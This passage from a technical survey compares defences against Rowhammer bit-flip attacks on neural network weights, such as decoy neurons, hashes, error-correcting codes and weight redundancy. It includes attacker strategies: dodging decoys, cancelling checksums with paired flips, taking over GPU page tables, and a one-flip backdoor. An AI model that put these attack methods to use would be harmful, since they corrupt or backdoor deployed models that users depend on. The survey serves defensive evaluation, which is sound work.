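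After an alarm, the system overwrites the damaged grid with the clean copy from protected memory. The repaired network still contains its decoys, so the defender doesn't have to embed them again.

Repairing the decoys doesn't undo flips elsewhere in the network, but it often restores most of the accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe three attacks on VGG-16 that reduced accuracy to below 11%. The decoys caught 10 of 13 flips in one attack, all 6 in another and 6 of 10 in the third, and repairing them restored accuracy to between 90.31% and 91.34%. In all three attacks, the first three flips landed on decoys. The attack's search selects later flips for a network already damaged by the earlier ones, so the later flips do much less harm once the earlier ones are repaired.

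Decoys can also make an attacker predictable. Three weights had bits flipped in all three attacks, although each attack used different data.

An operator might get even better results in practice, because the experiments applied all of an attack's flips before repairing any. Each additional flip took DeepHammer about four seconds, whereas inference on a ResNet-20 with decoys takes 1.24 milliseconds. A busy system would run over 3,000 checks between flips, so it could repair the first decoy before the attacker reached the second. The attacker could hammer the same bit again, but the system would repair it again, and the operator would have had several warnings.

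### What the decoys add and what they catch

Liu and colleagues tested five image classifiers and one speech recogniser, all with 8-bit weights. They placed decoys in ten layers of each network, except AlexNet, which has only eight. The costs were as follows:

| Network | Accuracy lost, one-shot (points) | Accuracy lost, retraining (points) | Extra storage | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
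| VGG-16 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| AlexNet | 1.43 | 1.31 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 1.93 | 1.73 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28 (speech) | 0.61 | 1.15 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

With the one-shot decoys in place, each network was attacked 50 times with each of seven methods. Three of the methods ignored the defence and four tried to get around it. The system detected all 2,100 attempts. A miss rate of about 6% could still produce 50 detections out of 50 in a single setting, but the combined result suggests that gradient-guided attacks rarely miss every decoy.

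Restoration was less reliable. Liu and colleagues count a network as restored if its accuracy after repair is within 3 points of the original network without decoys. On average, this happened in 90.33% of the progressive bit search attacks, 90% of the *T-BFA* attacks and 85.33% of the DeepHammer attacks. DeepHammer's flips were harder to catch because it is limited to one flip per page, which spreads them out.

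The accuracy criterion is poorly suited to *T-BFA*, which redirects one class and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. On ImageNet, one class out of 1,000 accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A network could therefore count as restored while still giving the attacker's chosen answer for that class.

If the system detects an attack but the repair is incomplete, the operator can still reload the whole model from disk. Restoring the decoys mainly keeps the service running until then, so the 100% detection rate is the more important result.

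Two comparisons suggest that the lure itself contributes to this detection rate. In ResNet-20, Liu and colleagues had to watch at least half of the ordinary neurons, chosen at random, to detect more than 90% of attacks. This added 1.82 milliseconds to the normal response time of 1.13 milliseconds. With decoys, watching 2.8% of the neurons added 0.11 milliseconds and detected every attack. Watching naturally very active neurons without altering them detected a much smaller share of the flips than watching decoys did, partly because a neuron that is very active for some inputs may be quiet for others.

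The results for MobileNet-V2 are harder to explain. Its γ of 1.1 raises the gradients by only 10%, and its decoys make up about 0.1% of the stored weights. An attack on this network takes about three flips, yet at least one flip hit a decoy in each of the 350 attacks. Such a small increase in the gradients shouldn't be enough to draw flips to a random 0.1% of the weights this consistently. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly with several random placements of the decoys.

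### Attackers who try to avoid the decoys

Liu and colleagues built four attacks on top of DeepHammer for an expert attacker who doesn't know where the decoys are. The first skips the 2% of weights with the largest gradients. The second skips all weights leaving the most active 5% of neurons. The third attacks only that top 5%, on the assumption that the defender has hidden the decoys lower in the ranking. The fourth runs the search 50 times with different data, counts how many flips each neuron's weights receive, and skips every neuron with more than two.

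| Attack | Networks restored (average of six) | Flips, ResNet-20 | Flips, VGG-16 | Flips, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHammer, network without decoys | – | 16 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepHammer, unaware of the decoys | 85.33% | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| Skips the largest gradients | 76.33% | 17 | 75 | 3 |
| Skips the most active neurons | 74.67% | 20 | 80 | 3 |
| Attacks only the most active neurons | 82.33% | 17 | 62 | 3 |
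| Skips frequently hit neurons | 80.67% | 19 | 60 | 3 |

The lowest single restoration rate was 64%, for ResNet-34 under the attack that skips large gradients. All four attacks still triggered the alarm every time, because they left enough decoys among their possible targets that at least one flip hit a decoy.

When the attacker skipped more of the network, avoiding the most active 30% of neurons, the restoration rate fell by about 20%, but he needed over ten times as many flips on each of the three networks in that test. Most of the weights he skipped were ordinary ones that would have been useful to him.

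Counting hits also worked poorly. After 100 trial searches, the attacker had identified only a small share of the decoys. VGG-16 has 100 decoys and each search makes at most a few dozen flips, so the trials probably keep finding the most attractive decoys and miss the others. An attacker could exclude the decoys he has found, run the searches again, and repeat until no new ones appear. The tested attack excludes neurons only once, so its failure doesn't show that repeated exclusion would also fail.

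If the original network is public, an attacker who has the deployed weights could also find the decoys by comparing the two networks. After one-shot embedding with γ = 2, the weights leaving a decoy are all about half their original size, while the other weights are unchanged, so the comparison would reveal the position of every decoy without any trial searches. Retraining would hide the decoys better, since it changes weights throughout the network. Liu and colleagues did not test this comparison, but it suggests that the one-shot method is safest for networks whose original weights are private.

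### The price of the lure

Decoys make a network easier to break if the detector fails. DeepHammer needed an average of 16 flips to ruin the ordinary ResNet-20 but only 5 to ruin the version with decoys. At four seconds per flip, the hammering would take 20 seconds instead of about a minute. VGG-16 went from 41 flips to 22, and the speech recogniser from 6 to 3. The defences in earlier sections don't make the network easier to break when they fail. An attacker who disables a majority vote, for example, still has to ruin the network underneath.

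Attacking MobileNet-V2 took about three bit flips with or without decoys, and an attacker who avoided the decoys needed no extra flips. For a network this fragile, the scheme depends entirely on detecting the attack and restoring the weights.

The scheme depends on an intact detector, so the detector's code and stored sums need protected memory, as does the clean copy. An operator who turns the checks off to save time should also replace the network with the original.

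An attacker might also get past the checksums without disabling them. Flipping one weight's top bit from 0 to 1 lowers the sum by 128, and flipping another's from 1 to 0 raises it by 128. If both weights are in the same small grid, the sum doesn't change and the damage goes undetected. Weights in the same grid are usually next to each other in memory, so the limit of one flip per page normally prevents this. A defender who expects an attacker to overcome that limit should use a stronger checksum or compare the weights bit by bit.

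### When the attacker knows every decoy

An oracle attacker can avoid every decoy, so Liu and colleagues combine decoys with a second type of altered neuron, which they call "enhanced". Enhanced neurons use the same algebra with γ below 1, which makes flips less harmful rather than more.

With γ = 0.5, the neuron in the earlier example outputs 0.75 instead of 1.5, and its outgoing weight doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. A top-bit flip turns 0.80 into −0.48 and changes the contribution from 0.60 to −0.36. The change is −0.96, half that of the ordinary neuron.

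This works only if the larger weights still fit the layer's range. With a scale of 0.01, the largest weight the layer can store is 1.27, so a weight of 1.00 could not double to 2.00. Doubling the scale would make room for it, but a top-bit flip would then move any weight in the layer twice as far. The enhanced neuron would lose its advantage, and flips in the weights after ordinary neurons would do twice as much damage.

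The hybrid defence has three steps.

1. The defender ranks the layers by the size of their largest gradients and divides them into three groups.
2. In the most sensitive layers, every neuron becomes a decoy. In the middle group, the most active neurons become decoys and the most active half of the rest become enhanced neurons. The least sensitive layers stay as they are.
3. The checksums and the clean copy cover the decoys' weights, as before.

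The results for four networks were as follows:

| Network | Share of weights watched | Flips without the defence | Flips with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2.4% | 14 | 243 |
| VGG-16 | 0.15% | 41 | more than 500 |
| AlexNet | 1.06% | 15 | 181 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.42% | 10 | 130 |

For ResNet-20, increasing the number of decoy neurons from 22 to 28 raised the number of bit flips the attacker needed from 82 to 243.

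These numbers apply to an attacker who avoids the enhanced neurons as well as the decoys. Liu and colleagues reason that he will see no benefit in attacking neurons whose weights take more flips to exploit. But the checksums don't cover the enhanced neurons, so he can flip their weights without raising an alarm. With γ = 0.5, each flip there does about half as much damage as before. If an attack through those weights once took 20 flips, it would now take roughly 40, far fewer than 243. An oracle who can use every unwatched weight can't need more flips than one who uses only some of them, and he may need many fewer.

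Luring the attacker also contributes little to the increase. An attacker who never touches the decoys isn't affected by their γ, and flips in the weights that feed the decoys do the same damage as before. The defender could probably get the same protection without making the network more fragile by monitoring the same weights and leaving them unaltered. Against an oracle, the scheme is a form of selective hardening, with a checksum and a clean copy for the protected set.

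Liu and colleagues don't report how much the hybrid defence reduces accuracy, although it alters many more neurons than the basic scheme and uses a γ of 5 for VGG-16's decoys. They also give no hybrid results for MobileNet-V2, the network that most needs the extra protection.

### Crossfire

Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Crossfire*, tested decoys on graph neural networks. These take in data made of nodes and connections, such as molecules, in which the atoms are nodes and the bonds are connections. They make three objections to NeuroPots:

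- Random placement can miss important neurons and pick ones that are inactive.
- A single γ ignores differences between neurons, so it causes larger rounding errors than necessary.
- The system never checks the other weights, so the operator can't know whether a repair was complete without testing the network's accuracy again.

The third objection is the most serious because if only some of an attack's flips land on decoys, the scheme does not reveal the rest. NeuroPots partly answers the first objection by avoiding neurons that are always inactive, and placing decoys at random helps keep them secret.

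Crossfire prepares the network in four steps.

1. It sets the smallest 75% of the weights to zero. Bit-flip attacks often target weights close to zero, so many of the attacker's flips will now land on weights whose correct value is exactly zero.
2. It runs a few unlabelled inputs through the network, treats the network's own answers as correct, and computes the gradients. The neurons with the largest total gradients in each layer become decoys.
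3. It gives each decoy its own factor. The maximum rises by 10% with each layer, and decoys with larger gradients get factors closer to it. With a starting γ of 2, the maximum in layer 3 is 2 × 1.1³, or about 2.66. The least sensitive decoy in each layer gets a factor of 1 and so has no added lure.
4. It stores a hash, a short code computed from the data, for each layer and for the sum of each row and column of weights.

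A changed layer hash triggers the alarm, and the row and column hashes show which weights to repair. If a damaged weight belongs to a decoy, Crossfire restores it from the clean copy. Otherwise, it checks whether the value is outside the layer's original range. If it is, Crossfire clears the top bit. For example, if all the original weights were between −50 and 60 and a top-bit flip turned 6 into −122, clearing that bit restores the 6. If the value is still within the range, as when a flip turns 14 into 46, Crossfire sets it to zero. Finally, it uses the layer hash to check whether the layer is identical to the original.

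Kummer and colleagues tested a five-layer network on six sets of molecules, with 5 to 55 flips per attack. They used progressive bit search and an attack designed for graph networks, which tries to make the network give the same output for different graphs. Averaging their results over the six datasets gives:

| Attack | Defence | Flips detected | Networks restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | NeuroPots | 79% | 39% |
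| Progressive bit search | Crossfire | 96% | 59% |
| Graph-network attack | NeuroPots | 46% | 9% |
| Graph-network attack | Crossfire | 96% | 31% |

Both schemes detected nearly every attack, because finding a single flip is enough to detect one. They differed in how many flips they found and how often they restored every weight. The paper's headline figure, a 21.8% higher probability of exact restoration, is a difference in percentage points, from roughly 23% to 45% overall.

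Under progressive bit search, NeuroPots was more likely than Crossfire to restore the network exactly on two of the six datasets, succeeding on one of them 52% of the time versus 43% for Crossfire. Crossfire's advantage was clearest against the graph-network attack. On the dataset with 128 prediction tasks, that attack reduced the network's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, from 0.21 to about 0.07. NeuroPots raised it to 0.14 and Crossfire to 0.19.

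A network can work well without being restored exactly. For progressive bit search attacks of up to 25 flips, Crossfire restored prediction quality completely, and the best competing method reached 98.6%. Reloading a damaged layer from a trusted file also repairs it exactly every time. Kummer and colleagues consider reloading too slow, but the layer hashes would at least limit it to the damaged layers.

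Most of Crossfire's gain in detection probably comes from hashing all the weights, since that finds flips wherever they land. The experiments don't test Crossfire without decoys, so they don't show how much the decoys still contribute. Decoys should help with repair, because a decoy hit by a flip is certain to have a clean copy.

Decoys chosen by gradient are also less secret than randomly placed ones, because an expert attacker with similar data could run the same calculation and find many of them. If the attacker avoided the decoys, the hashes would still detect the flips, but the flips would be harder to repair. Kummer and colleagues suggest that the many zeroed weights leave such an attacker with fewer good options, but they tested only the two attacks above, neither of which tries to avoid decoys.

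### Fewer decoys in a sturdier network

A defender can also train the network to be less sensitive before adding decoys. Pranto and colleagues combined their Hessian-aware training, which penalises sharp curvature of the loss, with NeuroPots and counted how many flips it took to reduce accuracy by a tenth:

| Network | Ordinary training | Hessian-aware training, same number of decoys | Hessian-aware training, fewer decoys |
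|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11 flips (25 decoys) | 21 flips (25 decoys) | 12 flips (10 decoys) |
| ResNet-18 | 15 flips (50 decoys) | 34 flips (50 decoys) | 15 flips (20 decoys) |
| ResNet-50 | 17 flips (150 decoys) | 31 flips (150 decoys) | 16 flips (30 decoys) |

The defender can therefore keep the same number of decoys and roughly double the number of flips an attacker needs, or use 60% to 80% fewer decoys for about the same protection. Cutting the decoys from 150 to 30 reduced the ResNet-50's inference time from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds and the defence's storage from 99 to 34 kilobytes.

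Much of this gain seems to come from Hessian-aware training alone. In a separate test without decoys, Pranto and colleagues found that this training increased the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance from 13 to 31 for ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 for ResNet-50. These increases are proportionally at least as large as those with decoys.

The numbers in the table also mean something different from Liu and colleagues' numbers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, decoys reduced the number of flips needed to break the network by creating new weak points. In the table above, more decoys go with more flips, probably because Pranto and colleagues counted flips while the system was repairing the decoys, though they don't say so. The table gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show whether 30 decoys catch attacks as reliably as 150.

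Training with this method took about ten times as long as ordinary training in the larger experiments, or 1.18 times as long when Pranto and colleagues applied it only to the last few layers.

### Attacks that don't follow gradients

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only gradient-guided attacks. The basic version of Deep Neural Lesion, an attack by Galil and colleagues, flips the signs of the largest weights without computing gradients. One-shot embedding shrinks a decoy's weights by dividing them by γ, which makes this attack less likely to target them.

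The stronger version doesn't favour decoys either. It adds a gradient term, |θg + ½θ²g²|, to the weight's magnitude |θ|. Embedding divides θ by γ and multiplies the gradient g by γ, so the gradient term stays the same while the magnitude shrinks.

Flipping the sign of a decoy's weight also does no extra damage. It changes the next neuron's sum by −2 × (w/γ) × γo = −2wo, the same as without the decoy. Decoys attract attacks on 8-bit weights because flipping the top bit changes every weight by the same amount, regardless of its size. A sign flip instead changes a weight in proportion to its size, which cancels the effect of γ.

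None of the works above tests decoys against a magnitude-based attack, so this is an inference from the formulas. It applies only to one-shot embedding, since retraining doesn't necessarily shrink the decoys' weights. A defender could test it by running Deep Neural Lesion on a network with decoys and counting how many flips hit decoys.

CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, doesn't use gradients either. It targets biases and normalisation weights, which the decoys' checksums don't cover.

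## What each scheme costs and how many extra flips it demands

Researchers have rarely tested two of these defences in the same way. They used different networks, attacks and definitions of success, so a scheme that multiplies the number of flips an attacker needs by 12 isn't necessarily safer than one that multiplies it by 2. The table therefore doesn't rank the schemes. In it, (m) marks a figure measured on hardware or in simulation, (c) marks a calculated figure, and a dash marks a figure missing from the published work. The last two rows are coding schemes, which are alternatives to redundancy.

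| Scheme | Extra memory | Extra computation | Accuracy lost (points) | Needs protected memory | Persistent faults | Flips before and after | Strongest opponent tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TMR, vote on bits | 200% (c) | Three times the reads (c) | 0 (c) | For the voter | Corrects them unless two copies match | 13 to 26, ResNet-18 (c) | None |
| Two extra copies of each top bit, 8-bit weights | 25% (c) | – | 0 (c) | For the voter | Corrects top bits only | – | None |
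| Shielding 1% of weights (Galil and colleagues) | 2 to 4% with a list of positions (c) | – | 0 (c) | Yes | Restores shielded weights only | – | Attacker probably unaware of the defence |
| Moving vulnerable memory rows (Zhou and colleagues) | None | – | 0 (c) | Special memory chip | Prevents flips, repairs none | Six times as many additional flips with 8,000 protected bits as with 2,000, VGG-11 (m) | Attacker who knows of the defence |
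| Forget and Rewire (Nazari and colleagues) | 2.7 to 9.3% (m) | 0 to 2.5% (m) | 0.10 to 1.97 (m) | No | Weakens them, repairs none | 86 to 210 for an expert, CIFAR-10; 1.68 times for an oracle (m) | Oracle |
| Checker network (*DeepDyve*) | About 1%, CIFAR-10 (c) | 2.6 to 36.8% (m) | 0 (c) | Advisable for the checker | Raises an alarm, then repeats the wrong answer | – | Attacker unaware of the checker |
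| Fixed test input (Tahmasivand and colleagues) | 1.9 to 5% (m) | 1.0 to 7.7% (m) | 0 (c) | For the reference values | Repairs up to 50 weights per layer | – | Attacker unaware of the test |
| Decoys (Liu and colleagues) | 0.1 to 1.3% (m) | 1.1 to 9.7% (m) | 0.10 to 1.93 (m) | Yes | Restores the decoys' weights | 16 to 5 if unaware, 17 to 20 if avoiding decoys, ResNet-20 (m) | Expert |
| Decoys with enhanced neurons (Liu and colleagues) | – | – | – | Yes | Restores watched weights | 14 to 243, ResNet-20 (m) | Oracle who also avoids enhanced neurons |
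| *DeepNcode* | 50 to 125% | Negligible | 0 | For the decoder | Makes them harder to cause | Up to 12.4 times, 8-bit networks (m) | Published attacks with full knowledge of the model |
| SANAI (Rahaman and colleagues) | 0 | – | 0.00, CIFAR networks (m) | For a secret key | Corrects protected layers | 26 to about 600, Qwen2-0.5B (m) | Attacker who knows how the code groups weights |

The factor of 1.68 for Forget and Rewire looks low partly because Nazari and colleagues let the attacker know every rewired connection. For decoys with enhanced neurons, the attacker doesn't target a large group of unwatched weights, which is part of why the 243 flips seem high. The argument for full voting is the simplest, but the scheme has no measured flip count.

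### An 8-billion-parameter model

A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 gigabytes. Each defence would add the following, with some cheaper rivals at the bottom:

| Defence | Extra storage | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full TMR | 16 GB | 200% |
| Two extra copies of every top bit | 2 GB | 25% |
| Clean copy of 1% of the weights, with a list of positions | 0.16 to 0.41 GB | 2 to 5% |
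| Checker with 1% as many weights | 0.08 GB | 1% |
| *DeepNcode* | 4 to 10 GB | 50 to 125% |
| Error correction in graphics memory | 0.5 GB | 6.25% |
| One 32-byte hash per megabyte | 0.26 MB | 0.003% |

Three full copies would fit on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes, but would take up half its memory. Voting on only the top bits is also much faster than full TMR. With the 1,000-gigabyte-per-second memory from the earlier example, it lowers the single-user limit from 125 tokens per second to 100, while full TMR lowers it to about 42.

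For the shielded 1%, the list of positions again takes up more space than the weights. A plain list takes up 330 megabytes and the most compact encoding about 81, compared with 80 for the clean copy of the weights. This copy is too large for most processor caches, unlike ResNet-18's.

An 80-megabyte checker adds little overhead, but it probably wouldn't be accurate enough. In tests by Rahaman and colleagues, the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 had a perplexity of 67.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 7.95 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and a checker trained to imitate its task model would do better. But it would probably still disagree with an unattacked task model often enough to hide all but the crudest attacks.

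Few of the published results come from models this large. *DeepDyve*'s CIFAR-10 task network had 58 million weights, and Liu and colleagues tested only image and speech classifiers. The largest model in Forget and Rewire was BERT-large, with 334 million weights. If preparation time, nearly ten days for BERT-large, grows in proportion to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about eight months.

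*DeepNcode* covers ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. Galil and colleagues attacked large language models, but they tested shielding against progressive bit search on image classifiers.

The exceptions are the fixed test input and SANAI. Tahmasivand and colleagues tried the fixed test input on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Rahaman and colleagues tested SANAI against random errors on models of up to 13 billion parameters and against sign-flip attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model. But their 23-fold increase in the flips an attack needs comes from a model with half a billion parameters.

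### What attackers can flip now

Until 2025, Rowhammer attacks on networks targeted the processor's main memory, although most large models run on graphics cards. *GPUHammer* then produced eight flips in four banks (separately addressed blocks of memory) of an A6000 graphics card. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that the search took roughly 30 hours.

The attacker aims a flip much as in main memory. He frees a stretch of memory that contains a weak cell, and the victim's model reuses it. He can shift the model in steps of 256 bytes to put a different weight on the weak cell each time. *GPUHammer* tried this with four cells and five image classifiers that used 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the cells lined up with the highest exponent bit. With one of them, a single flip at the most damaging of 50 placements cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. For that cell,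 eight attempts were enough on average to remove over 99% of a model's accuracy. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits and did almost no harm.

In an 8-bit model, each byte stores one weight. Three of the eight flips were in the second-highest bit of their byte and only one was in the top bit, so voting on top bits alone would have stopped only that one.

Several stronger attacks followed in 2026. *GeForge* produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on a second card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUBreach* (2026) used flips to take over the host computer and tamper with program code. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) was the largest advance. Memory chips detect heavily accessed rows and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also access dummy rows to divert the refreshes. Earlier attacks on graphics cards accessed the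 dummy rows as often as the rows that cause the flips. Lin and colleagues worked out when the chip does these refreshes and used the time in between to hammer the flip-causing rows about 6.6 times as hard.

They compare flips per gigabyte with error correction switched off. The last column converts these to the unit used earlier for main memory:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | Flippable bits per million |
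|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 | 0.002 |
| *GeForge* | A6000 | 18 | 0.002 |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 | 0.005 |
| Hu and colleagues | A6000 | 758 | 0.09 |
| Lin and colleagues | A4000 | 72,768 | 8.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | A4500 | 75,024 | 8.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | A6000 | 114,488 | 13 |
| Lin and colleagues | A5000 | 377,552 | 44 |

Hu and colleagues themselves report a higher figure, around 2,000 flips per gigabyte. They tested 25 cards and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable, so the weakness isn't limited to one card. The A5000's rate is higher than the median DDR4 module's rate of 33 per million, mentioned earlier.

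These numbers cover flips at any location, which are much easier to cause than flips in a chosen list of weights. *GPUHammer* changed one weight at a time, and the later attacks mainly aimed to take over the machine. Of the Rowhammer attacks on networks described earlier, DeepHammer flipped the most chosen bits, 24 on DDR3 memory in 2020.

Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory common in data centres. This may only be because their access patterns don't suit those chips.

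### Error correction in memory

The A6000 can store an error-correcting code alongside its data, but the feature is off by default. Lin and colleagues infer that it uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. Such a code corrects one flipped bit in the 16 bytes and detects two, but it can miss three. The check bytes take up 6.25% of memory, and *GPUHammer* measured a slowdown of 3 to 10% on machine-learning tasks.

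With error correction on, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed. In the missed case, three bits had flipped and the error-correcting code mistakenly flipped a fourth. Each of the 94 detected errors shut the card down until it was reset. The attack is therefore much more useful for stopping the service than for quietly changing a model's answers.

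Programs on the card can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the shutdown, long enough for the 8-gigabyte model to produce roughly one token. An attacker who has prepared can also take over the host computer in that time. The preparation took Lin and colleagues about four days. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides computing power for research, passes on NVIDIA's advice to switch error correction on but not to rely on it alone. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which parts of main memory the card can reach.

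### When a higher flip count matters

An attacker who wants to flip one particular bit of the 8-gigabyte model on a 48-gigabyte card has about 156 million positions to try if he can slide the model through the other 40 gigabytes in 256-byte steps. The expected number of positions that put the chosen bit on a weak cell is 0.3 at the 2025 density of weak cells and about 2,000 at the A6000's 2026 density.

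Now suppose the operator keeps three copies and votes. As with copies on separate pages, having to hit two costs the attacker little if the memory manager places each copy separately. If the copies sit in a single 24-gigabyte block at fixed distances from each other, two matching bits must land on weak cells at the same time. The block has 94 million possible positions, and the expected number that work is

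94,000,000 × 3 × (0.0000133)² ≈ 0.05

So the same doubling can be nearly worthless or a serious obstacle, depending on how the operator lays out the copies. The calculation assumes that weak cells are scattered at random and that only one bit suits the attack, and it ignores the direction in which each cell flips. An attacker with 20 suitable bits would again have about one working position.

This matters most for attacks that need very few flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* shows that one flip can plant a backdoor in a floating-point network, and the backdoor works 99.6% of the time on average. A defense that multiplies the required flips by 1.68 would force the attacker to make a second flip, which is not much harder on a card with 100,000 weak cells per gigabyte. A checksum over all the weights would detect the change however few bits were flipped, so detection is more useful against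 this attack than raising the number of flips required. The attack has not been shown on 8-bit weights, where Tol and colleagues needed ten flips for a backdoor.

Flip counts don't matter if the attacker targets the page table instead of the weights. The page table records which memory each program may use, and changing one entry can give the attacker's program access to the whole card. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues took over all four cards this way in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes, including the search for a suitable flip. With *GPUHammer*'s weaker hammering, the same attack took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

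Once the attacker has write access, he can change all three copies of a weight, or both a decoy and its checksum. Hu and colleagues extended this access to the host computer's main memory. Only data the attacker still can't write to, such as a clean copy on another machine, remains trustworthy.

### Checksums and codes

Checksums were an early alternative to redundancy. RADAR, published in 2021, stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. *DeepNcode* cites a detection rate of 96.1% for RADAR on ResNet-18, with under 1% extra computation and 5.6 kilobytes of storage, or about one checksum per 500 weights. It also notes that one additional flip, in the checksum, defeats RADAR unless the checksums are in secure on-chip memory. HASHTAG, from the same year, uses hashes and reportedly detected every attack on ResNet-18 with 1.8 kilobytes of storage.

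For the 8-billion-parameter model, storing one hash per megabyte of weights takes 256 kilobytes. Reading all the weights takes 8 milliseconds, so a check every second uses 0.8% of the memory bandwidth, plus the arithmetic for the hashes. If a hash doesn't match, a disk that reads 1,000 megabytes per second can replace the damaged megabyte in a millisecond, whereas reloading the whole model takes 8 seconds. The operator should put the replacement somewhere else in memory, because the attacker already knows of a weak cell at the old location.

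*DeepNcode* makes each useful change take more flips, but it doesn't detect them. It stores every weight as a longer bit pattern, chosen so that the values attackers usually want to swap differ in many bits. In the paper's example, one flip turns an unprotected 4-bit weight of 5 into −3. DeepNcode stores the weight in 7 bits and gives those two values opposite patterns, so the same change takes seven flips. In tests with three published attacks, the number of flips needed rose by up to 7.6 times for 4-bit networks and 12.4 times for 8-bit ones.

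Some attacks could need fewer extra flips than those factors suggest. In any set of 16 seven-bit patterns, at least two differ in three places or fewer, so some changes in the example take at most three flips. An attacker who knows the code could search for harmful changes among these. If the decoder replaces an invalid pattern with the nearest valid one, two flips can be enough.

Keeping three copies is an inefficient error-correcting code. Three copies of 8 bits take up 24 bits, and two flips can change the result. The Golay code stores 12 bits of data in the same 24 bits and corrects any three flips, so an attacker needs at least four. Decoding it takes more work than a majority vote.

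SANAI adds no memory because it stores its check bits inside the weights, but its strength depends on the secret key that decides which weights share a group. When Rahaman and colleagues put neighbouring weights in the same group, an attack with 500 flips overloaded 22 groups of a ResNet-18, but the same flips overloaded none when the key scattered the weights.

On Qwen2-0.5B, 650 errors planned with a stolen key raised perplexity to only 1,170, compared with 37,635 when the grouping was public. The key has to stay in protected memory, but it is tiny.

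SANAI's main results cover error rates of up to 12%, or 120,000 bits per million. Even the A5000 has only 44 flippable bits per million, so the scheme tolerates far more random errors than Rowhammer would cause. Its resistance to flips chosen by an attacker is more useful. A chip version checks weights as they arrive and adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area, but it only detects errors, and software must repair them. 4-bit weights have too few spare bits to hold the check bits.

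### What redundancy still adds

If hashes and a clean copy on disk can detect and repair flipped weights using a fraction of the memory, there must be another reason to keep extra copies in memory. One reason is that a majority vote repairs a weight without a trusted original. This is useful on a satellite that can't reliably fetch the file again, or for a model that has kept learning since its last backup.

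Voting also gives the right answer at once. With a check every second, a flipped bit can affect about 125 tokens before the operator notices. For a chatbot, the system can hold back each response until the next check passes, as Tahmasivand and colleagues do with their test input. A vehicle's control system can't wait that long, although a small classifier is quick to check. Reading all 11.7 megabytes of ResNet-18 takes about 12 microseconds at 1,000 gigabytes per second, and reloading them from disk takes about 12 milliseconds.

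Weight hashes also miss faults outside the weights, such as arithmetic errors or the kind of program code tampering that *GPUBreach* demonstrated. A checker network or a second full copy can catch these faults by comparing answers, as long as it doesn't run the same damaged code.

Multiple copies of a network on one card don't help if the card crashes. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could crash an A6000 with error correction about once an hour. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, the machine is unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. An operator who has to keep the service running needs a second machine, which can also hold the second copy.

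Detection and reloading are enough for an operator who has an intact copy of the weight file, can delay answers or tolerate a few bad ones, and keeps the hashes out of the attacker's reach. Many online services meet these conditions.

### Combining schemes

The benefits of two defences multiply when each makes a different step harder. Spreading work over several neurons forces an attacker to change more weights, and a code like *DeepNcode*'s forces him to flip more bits in each weight. If he has to change 1.68 times as many weights and each takes at least three flips, he needs about five times as many flips. This figure is calculated, not measured, since Nazari and colleagues worked with 32-bit weights and *DeepNcode* with 4-bit and 8-bit ones. Error correction in memory and majority voting should also combine well, because the attacker would need matching errors in two copies, and both would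 have to get past the code.

Other pairs of defenses overlap. Decoys add little to detection in a system that already hashes every weight, and they make the network easier to break if the hashing fails.

Two detectors can also miss many of the same attacks. If each misses 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25%. But an attacker who knows both will look for flips that neither detects, and the combined miss rate could then be as high as 5%.

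Combining schemes always adds their overheads together. For the 8-billion-parameter model, error correction, a hash per megabyte and the fixed test input with repair data would together take up 0.65 to 0.9 gigabytes. The added time could approach 20% if each part were at the top of its measured range. Nobody has tested this combination. An attacker who takes over the host through the page table could switch off all three, unless another machine holds the hashes and does the checking.
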